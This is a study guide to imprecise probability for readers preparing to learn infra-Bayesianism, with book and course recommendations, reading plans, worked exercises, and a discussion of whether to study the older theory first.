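Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) is still the fullest defence of the theory. Chapters 2 and 3 develop coherence, natural extension and the envelope theorem, chapter 5 argues for imprecision against its critics, and chapter 6 covers conditional prices. The *Documentation* guide from the Society for Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications (SIPTA) lists the book as out of print, so you will probably need a library copy.

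*Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), edited by Augustin, Coolen, de Cooman and Troffaes, is the better purchase for most people. Members of SIPTA wrote it as an accessible overview. Each chapter has its own authors, so the notation is a little uneven, but you can read selectively. *Lower Previsions* (2014), by Troffaes and de Cooman, is harder. It proves all its results, often on infinite spaces. Chapter 8, on linear previsions and duality, is closer to the infra-Bayesian duality theorem than any other chapter in these books. The book's second half extends the theory to unbounded gambles, which infra-Bayesian papers seldom use.

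Three shorter works are free online. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry is the easiest place to find out what philosophers dispute, but you won't learn to calculate from it. Miranda's survey states the main theorems of Walley's theory compactly and has worked examples. Wheeler's essay suits a Bayesian who wants to know which assumptions change, since it starts from the gambles an agent would accept.

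| Text | Length | Assumes | Most useful parts here | Free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walley (1991) | About 700 pages | Probability and some statistics | Chapters 2, 3, 5 and 6 | No |
| Augustin and others (2014) | A little over 400 pages | Undergraduate probability | Chapters 1, 2, 7, 8 and 11 | No |
| Troffaes and de Cooman (2014) | About 400 pages | Analysis and some topology | Chapters 3, 4, 6 and 8 | No |
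| Miranda's survey | About 30 pages | Probability and ease with proofs | Unconditional theory first, then conditional | Yes |
| Wheeler's essay | About 30 pages | Bayesian probability | Desirable gambles and lower previsions | Yes |
| Stanford Encyclopedia | A long article | Very little | Sections 2 and 3 | Yes |

Readers who find Miranda's survey too dense can try Quaeghebeur's short open-access chapter, "Introduction to the Theory of Imprecise Probability", which is for people who have to build uncertainty models from limited data.

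### Courses with slides and video

SIPTA has run a week-long school roughly every two years since 2004. The twelfth, held in Munich from 27 to 31 July 2026, covered foundations, philosophy, decision making, statistics and machine learning, and ended with a practical session. LMU Munich's *2026 Summer School on Imprecise Probabilities in Munich* (2026) links to the programme and lecture materials on the school's website, which was still online in late November. The next school is due in 2028. For Munich, SIPTA charged students who registered early €140, including lunches, and offered grants to cover the fee.

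The Munich slides to start with are Quaeghebeur's *Imprecise probability foundations* (2026), from the first day. They begin with ordinary probability and work up to credal sets, desirable gambles and lower expectations. There are 302 slides, but they go quickly because many just add a line to the previous one. A second set of 42 slides has extra exercises, some with full solutions. In one exercise, you have drawn a red, a green, a red and two white balls from an urn, and want the probability that the next ball is white or black, a colour not yet drawn. Using the imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2, Quaeghebeur gives an interval from 2/7 to 4/7.

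If you learn better from lectures, you can watch recorded introductions from the 2020 and 2022 schools. Ignacio Montes's 2020 introduction comes with exercises and solutions, and Gert de Cooman's 2022 introduction has four videos. SIPTA also lists a 2024 lecture on imprecise stochastic processes and a 2022 lecture by Cozman on Markov decision processes with imprecise probabilities.

Ryan Martin taught a graduate course at North Carolina State University in autumn 2022, and NC State's *Slides, lecture videos, etc* (2022) has slides and a video for nearly every lecture. From week 7 the course covers statistical inference and machine learning, with a lot of time on Martin's own methods, which use possibility measures. Three of these later lectures are worth watching for infra-Bayesianism: week 9a on sets of posteriors, 11a on the imprecise Dirichlet model, and 13b on decisions. Week 13b computes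 lower and upper expected utilities as Choquet integrals, a shortcut that doesn't work for every credal set.

Someone coming from machine learning might prefer *Topic Assignment / Papers*, the reading list for a 2025 seminar at the CISPA research centre. Its foundational readings include the Stanford Encyclopedia entry and *Credal Learning Theory*, and later readings cover classification and regression.

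### Seminars and conferences

The easiest way to meet people in the field is through the free online seminar that SIPTA holds about once a month, except in summer. The talks go on YouTube but the question sessions don't, which is a good reason to attend live. The talk closest to infra-Bayesian work is Marnix Suilen's introduction, from 6 May 2026, to robust partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees only part of the current state.

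The main conference is ISIPTA, which SIPTA has held every odd year since 1999. The fourteenth was in Bielefeld in July 2025. Another is due in 2027, but as of 20 November 2026 SIPTA's *News* listed no place or date. The proceedings of all past conferences are online, as are tutorials from several of them, including Miranda's introduction to coherent lower previsions and de Cooman's tutorial on the betting interpretation.

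ISIPTA is small enough for a newcomer to talk to most of the specialists. Dąbrowska's (2025) *Report on ISIPTA 2025* puts SIPTA's membership at roughly 150 and describes sessions in which eight people each speak for four to nine minutes, then discuss their work beside posters for an hour. WPMSIIP, a more informal workshop series, ran every year from 2008 to 2019, but SIPTA's *Related events* lists none since.

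### Kosoy's reading list and other infra-Bayesian resources

Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* recommends no book, survey or article on imprecise probability. It is a self-study list for the wider research programme that infra-Bayesianism belongs to, and it has an entry for "Robust/infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning". Otherwise the closest items are general mathematics and learning theory:

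- Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications*, especially chapters 1 to 4. Chapter 4 proves the Hahn-Banach theorem, which supplies separating hyperplanes in infinite dimensions.
- Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples*, especially chapters 4 to 6. The numbering depends on the edition, but these chapters include martingales and Markov chains in both the fourth and the fifth.
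- *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, especially chapters 1 to 3.
- Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, especially parts II, III, V and VIII.
- A 2023 paper by Foster, Golowich and Han on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Appel and Kosoy later adapted to credal sets.

Kosoy uses the list with scholars in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and keeps it more or less up to date. Kosoy therefore seems to have left out the older books because researchers in this programme don't need them, or at least the omission suggests that they manage without them.

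Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is the best starting point on the infra-Bayesian side. Part one gives the motivation, and part two reviews ordinary reinforcement learning theory, including regret, traps and learnability. Part three repeats those ideas with credal sets as hypotheses, so knowledge of imprecise probability helps most there. Part four covers decision processes whose transitions are credal sets. It explains how an agent can merge states of a detailed model and keep a performance guarantee for the original, and gives an algorithm for finding the best policy over a finite number of steps. Part five extends credal sets to include measures whose total weight can be less than one, and applies them to repeated versions of Newcomb's problem and other puzzles about predictors. The sequence uses losses instead of rewards, so it minimises the highest expected loss where other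 treatments maximise the lowest expected reward, and its terms begin with "supra" instead of "infra".

Kosoy's lectures to MATS scholars in the winter of 2024 are also available as recordings. They cover much of the research programme but not infra-Bayesian physicalism, and the sound is poor. A separate lecture series on statistical learning theory, online since October 2025, has notes and homework for people who lack that background.

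Opportunities to work with Kosoy come up only occasionally. In February 2025 Kosoy asked for expressions of interest in a mentorship programme, and in January 2026 invited applications for mentorship through PIBBSS, a research fellowship. Both calls have closed, so an applicant has to watch for a new one.

### Two reading plans

The hours in both plans are the author's estimates, for someone who knows undergraduate probability and linear algebra. The short plan takes about 20 hours and is enough to follow infra-Bayesian work that uses only credal sets:

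1. Stanford Encyclopedia entry, sections 2 and 3 (2 hours).
2. *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities*, chapter 2, on lower previsions (5 hours). Miranda's survey is a free substitute.
3. Chapter 8 of the same book, on decision making (3 hours), or Troffaes's 2007 article on decision rules.
4. The five exercises below (2 hours).
5. Gelb's sequence, parts one to three (8 hours).

The long plan takes about 100 hours and is for someone who wants to check proofs or attempt research:

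| Reading | Subject | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Quaeghebeur's Munich slides and extra exercises | Foundations | 8 |
| *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities*, chapters 1 and 2 | Desirable gambles, lower previsions | 14 |
| Same book, chapters 3 and 4 | Independence, capacities and other special cases | 9 |
| Same book, chapters 7 and 8 | Statistical inference, decisions | 9 |
| Same book, chapter 11 | Stochastic processes | 6 |
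| Kreyszig, chapters 2 and 4 | Normed spaces, Hahn-Banach theorem | 16 |
| *Lower Previsions*, chapter 8 | Linear previsions and duality | 6 |
| Gelb's sequence, all five parts | Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning | 18 |
| Kosoy's thesis on imprecise bandits | Regret bounds with credal sets | 14 |

Only 52 of these hours go to imprecise probability itself. Quaeghebeur (2023), in *Uncertainty Representations and Reasoning*, describes a master's course at Eindhoven University of Technology with a study load of about 140 hours, for students who knew only classical probability and statistics. The plan therefore covers only a selection of the material, and someone who finds chapters 1 and 2 slow can expect to need more time than estimated.

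Readers who already know functional analysis can skip Kreyszig and spend the time on chapters 5 and 6 of Walley. Those more interested in learning algorithms than in duality could replace *Lower Previsions* with part II of *Bandit Algorithms*.

### Five exercises

1. **Prices.** A football match ends in a win, a draw or a loss for your team. You will pay up to 0.5 for a bet that pays 1 on "win or draw", 0.6 for one on "draw or loss", and 0.05 for one on a draw. Do these prices avoid sure loss, and are they coherent? If a win earns 3 points and a draw 1, what is the lowest expected number of points they allow?

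2. **Functionals.** A rule values every gamble at the average of its highest and lowest payoffs. Is this the lower expectation of some credal set when there are two outcomes? What about three?

3. **Decisions.** This one adapts an example from Quaeghebeur. Treatment 1 is effective with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 for patients with blood groups A, B, AB and O, and treatment 2 with probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. A cheap test, which can't tell A from B, finds five patients out of eight in "A or B", one in AB and two in O. Use these frequencies as probabilities. Which treatment does maximin choose for a random patient, and does it help to toss a fair coin?

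4. **Updating.** One forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and another gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Your credal set is the segment between them. You learn that it will not rain. What are bets that pay 1 on sun and 1 on cloud worth under the generalized Bayes rule? What are they worth under the infra-Bayesian update if your plan would have earned 0 in the rain, and if it would have earned 1?

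5. **Processes.** A train is late with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. A bet pays 1 if it is late on exactly one of the next two days. Find the bet's lower expectation if the probability is the same on both days and the days are otherwise independent. Then find it if the second day's probability can be anywhere in the range and can depend on what happened on the first.

**Answers**

1. They avoid sure loss, because under the distribution (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) every bet is worth at least its price. They are not coherent. The first two bets cost 1.1 together and pay 1, plus another 1 if there is a draw, so you are committed to paying 0.1 for the bet on a draw. The lowest expected number of points is 0.5, at (0, 0.5, 0.5).

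2. With two outcomes it is, because the average of the highest and lowest payoffs is the expectation under equal probabilities. With three it isn't. A bet on each single outcome is worth 1/2, which makes 1.5 in total, but the three bets together pay exactly 1. That violates superadditivity.

3. Maximin is indifferent, since each treatment's expected effectiveness ranges from 0.425 to 0.4875. Treatment 1 is worst if all five uncertain patients are in group A, and treatment 2 if all five are in group B. The coin does help. It gives about 0.456 whatever the split, because the two treatments' probabilities sum to 0.9 for both groups.

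4. Under the generalized Bayes rule, sun is worth 0.25 and cloud 0.5. The infra-Bayesian values are 0.25 and 0.75 if rain would have paid 0, and 0.5 each if it would have paid 1.

5. With a fixed probability *p* the bet is worth 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.2, giving 0.32. In the second case, work backwards. The bet is worth at least 0.5 after a late train and 0.2 after a punctual one, so its value at the start is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26.

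If you can do the first three without help, you are ready for part three of Gelb's sequence. The fifth prepares you for part four. The fourth matters most if you plan to read the 2020 posts, where the constants in the a-measures represent the payoff from the rain.

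## Deciding whether to study imprecise probability first

Both reading plans begin with imprecise probability, but nobody appears to have compared people who learned infra-Bayesianism in different orders. The evidence for any order is therefore limited to the papers' prerequisites and a few personal accounts. Those accounts come mostly from people who kept going, since people who give up on a subject seldom write about it.

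### What three entry documents require

A newcomer is likely to open one of three documents. The first technical post of the 2020 sequence defines infradistributions, part three of Gelb's sequence (August 2025) introduces credal sets as hypotheses, and the 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy proves regret bounds. The table lists the concepts a reader needs before the first main result of each. These results are the duality theorem in the 2020 post, the proposition that optimal policies learn any learnable countable class in Gelb's post, and the first regret bound in the paper.

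A text counts as supplying a concept if it teaches the concept or a standard version of it that the document adapts to credal sets. "Functional analysis" here includes related topology, measure theory and convex analysis.

| Document | Text that supplies them | Count | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 post | Imprecise probability | 3 | Closed convex hull, lower expectation, monotone concave functional |
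| | Functional analysis | 11 | Compact metric space, Borel σ-algebra, Banach space, continuous linear functional, dual space, signed measure, weak topology, closed convex cone, positive functional, uniform continuity, convex conjugate |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0 | |
| | None of them | 6 | A-measure, signed a-measure, upper completion, minimal point, normalisation, infradistribution |
| Gelb's post | Imprecise probability | 6 | Credal set, closed convex hull, Knightian uncertainty, one credal set per input, upper expectation, minimax |
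| | Functional analysis | 5 | Total variation distance, compactness, product topology, Hausdorff distance, continuous map |
| | Reinforcement learning | 10 | Probability kernel, history, policy, environment, discounted loss, regret, prior-averaged regret, Bayes-optimal policy, learnability, non-dogmatic prior |
| | None of them | 1 | Crisp causal law |
| Appel and Kosoy | Imprecise probability | 5 | Credal set, lower expectation, one credal set per action, maximin value, environment consistent with a set-valued model |
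| | Functional analysis | 3 | Compactness, measure with total weight below one, one-sided Hausdorff distance |
| | Reinforcement learning | 12 | Reward function, policy, environment, history, hypothesis class, regret, Hellinger distance, constrained and offset decision-estimation coefficients, Estimations to Decisions, online estimator, inaccuracy bound |
| | None of them | 2 | Fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, optimism bound |

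Imprecise probability supplies 3 of the 20 concepts in the 2020 post, 6 of 22 in Gelb's post and 5 of 22 in the paper. These counts are approximate, because you could split or merge some entries and a few belong to more than one subject. Walley also uses convex cones and a weak topology, and counting those would raise the 2020 post's figure to 5. But imprecise probability isn't the largest requirement of any of the three documents.

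The concepts of imprecise probability are also quick to define. Appel and Kosoy define credal sets and lower expectations in two sentences and a formula, and refer readers to the older field in a single footnote. The decision-estimation coefficients take several pages and come from recent research papers, so an ordinary reinforcement learning textbook may not cover them. An older text on imprecise probability mainly gives readers of these documents practice in reasoning with sets of distributions.

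### What people who learned the theory report

The most detailed account is *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) by the blogger adamShimi, who could not follow the 2020 posts "without going back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages". The trouble was measure theory and functional analysis. Assuming finitely many outcomes helped, because it turns the subject into linear algebra. With three outcomes, an a-measure is four non-negative numbers: three weights and a constant. But adamShimi also blamed the difficulty partly on links to earlier research that the posts left implicit or mentioned only briefly, and an older text would help with those.

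A group of research fellows whom Appel mentored in 2022 estimated that they spent about 400 hours in total on understanding the theory. They learned it mainly by working together through a set of exercises, which they then polished for other readers. In a comment on the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa, Appel recommended the exercises over "slogging through the old posts", because solving problems gives better feedback and people remember more. Appel also acknowledged that the exercises offer little motivation and vary unpredictably in difficulty. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), the published version, is for people who want to write their own proofs.

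Two other newcomers wrote up what they had worked out. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* applies the update rule to one concrete infradistribution and reports that updates become very sensitive to outliers when the agent cares a lot about outcomes that its earlier observations made unlikely. *an elementary introduction to infra bayesianism* is aimed at the level of a high-school probability class and has simple exercises, but it was posted "80%-baked", with the answers unfinished.

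Some readers got stuck earlier because they didn't understand what the objects were. One guessed that an inframeasure might be an ordinary Bayesian model whose possible events were other Bayesian agents. A few hours studying credal sets would have prevented that misunderstanding.

The largest recent group of newcomers, Aryal and colleagues, ran the 2026 experiments with infra-Bayesian agents. They were fourteen participants and a mentor in SPAR, a research mentorship programme. Their paper doesn't report what they studied, so its citations are the only clue. Five of its 14 references are infra-Bayesian posts, including the 2020 post and two by Gelb. Three are on imprecise probability, by Walley, Levi, and Edalat and colleagues, and are cited only in the discussion of related work. Aryal and colleagues cite the 2020 post for the minimal points that their software stores. These citations suggest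 that they built the agent from infra-Bayesian sources, though a reference list can't show what anyone read first.

MATS's *Agent Foundations* advertised Kosoy's mentorship and listed Kosoy's requirements for students, which were a background in the theory of computation, probability, general topology and functional analysis. Seven more subjects were a bonus, including statistical learning theory, control theory and game theory. Imprecise probability is in neither list, although the same page includes it among the research programme's tools.

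There seem to be no accounts by people who studied Walley before infra-Bayesianism. The existing accounts of learning infra-Bayesianism show that beginners struggle mostly with analysis and abstraction, but they can't show whether studying imprecise probability first would have saved time.

### The case for starting with the older theory

The main learning results since 2024 use only credal sets, which the older texts teach. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* doesn't go beyond them until its fifth and last part. On AXRP, Kosoy said that thinking about convex sets of distributions is enough for the basic intuition. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance doesn't need anything more general than credal sets.

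Studying imprecise probability first also lets you learn the ideas before the topology. The 2020 post uses eleven concepts from analysis to reach its duality theorem. The lower envelope theorem has the same structure, but for finitely many outcomes its proof needs only a separating hyperplane in ordinary space. Once you have used it to get from three prices to a triangle of distributions and back, you can learn the duality theorem as an extension of it.

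Older texts also cover problems, such as dilation, that someone could miss by reading only infra-Bayesian work.

Infra-Bayesian objects have finite examples too, so finite examples favour the older theory less than they seem to. adamShimi found them without taking a course on lower previsions. These arguments therefore support spending some hours on finite credal sets, from any source, but not reading all of Walley.

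### The case for skipping it

Kosoy and Appel worked out infra-Bayesianism without knowing the older theorems, so those theorems can't be a prerequisite. The theory also leaves out much of what Walley teaches, including his tests for sure loss and incoherence, his finitely additive probabilities and most of the debate about conglomerability.

The standard older texts cover little of what makes infra-Bayesianism difficult. An introduction to lower previsions won't cover regret or the weights and constants in the update rule. Reinforcement learning supplies 22 of the 44 concepts in the table's two 2025 documents, twice as many as imprecise probability. Someone following the long reading plan would spend 52 hours on the older theory before reaching the infra-Bayesian material.

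The founders' example is limited evidence for learners, who may lack the founders' time and mathematical skill. Diffractor and Vanessa had worked on the project for five months when they published the first posts, and they were skilled enough to invent whatever mathematics they needed. Their route also left other people to translate new names for old objects.

The case against studying imprecise probability first is convincing for a full course but not for a short introduction. The short plan spends about ten hours on the older theory. If learning infra-Bayesianism well would otherwise take a hundred hours or more, the plan only has to cut that time by a tenth to make up for those ten hours. A saving of that size is plausible for someone new to sets of distributions. It is much less plausible that the full course would save 52 hours for someone who only wants to read the papers.

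### Looking things up as you need them

You can also start with Gelb's sequence and turn to the older literature when a paper raises a question that it answers:

| What you come across | What to look up |
|---|---|
| "Lower prevision" in Kosoy's thesis | Coherence and the lower envelope theorem |
| An updated value that you want to report as a probability | The generalized Bayes rule and dilation |
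| A product of two infradistributions | Epistemic irrelevance and strong independence |
| A Bellman equation with a minimum inside it | Rectangularity |
| A minimum of expectations plus constants | Convex previsions and variational preferences |

This way you read only what you use. It also suits MATS's request that applicants have experience finding relevant prior work and filling gaps in their own knowledge.

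You may not be able to tell from a paper when an older result is relevant. A single footnote is easy to skip, and the 2020 posts use names that you won't find by searching the older literature. You can also misunderstand something without noticing that you need to look it up. Reading a short introduction to credal sets first reduces this risk because it helps you recognise the objects under their new names.

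### Advice by background

If you are a **Bayesian statistician**, the ten hours are worth spending. You already know about priors and conditioning, so you can go straight to what changes when a set of distributions replaces a single one. The likely mistake is to treat the set as uncertainty about one correct distribution and average over it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't do that. Kosoy answered that an average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about things the hypothesis was meant to leave open. If you can't see why an agent would want to leave them open, a little more time on credal sets would help. After that, your main gap will be reinforcement learning.

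A **pure mathematician** who knows functional analysis can skip the older theory at first. More than half the concepts in the 2020 post will be familiar, and the duality theorem will look like ordinary convex analysis. Working through the three-colour urn by hand is still useful, because a reader who can prove the theorem but can't explain what the constant in an a-measure stands for has probably learned the formalism without the decision problem behind it. The 2025 papers also require some bandit theory.

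For a **reinforcement learning researcher**, looking up concepts as needed is probably best. You will know about half the concepts in Gelb's post and in the paper by Appel and Kosoy, and robust decision processes are a natural starting point. You can test your understanding by explaining why, in the earlier example with two actions, an agent that always took A had no regret even though B gave more reward. If that seems like an error, it would help to review maximin and lower expectations before reading any regret proofs.

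The short plan is best for a **newcomer**, with both Walley and the 2020 posts left for later. You need undergraduate probability and linear algebra first. It helps to do exercises from the start, preferably with someone else, as the 2022 fellows did. If you can follow every page but can't do the exercises on prices and decisions, more reading won't help much, and it's better to make up smaller examples with two outcomes.

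Whatever your background, what to study next depends on where you get stuck. If you keep looking up dual spaces and weak topologies, you need an analysis text or a finite example, and more imprecise probability won't help. If you can follow the proofs but don't know why anyone would take a minimum over a set, it makes sense to go back to imprecise probability. If you have trouble with regret or exploration, a bandit textbook would help. And if you have spent 20 hours on lower previsions without opening an infra-Bayesian paper, it's time to open one, even if you don't feel ready.
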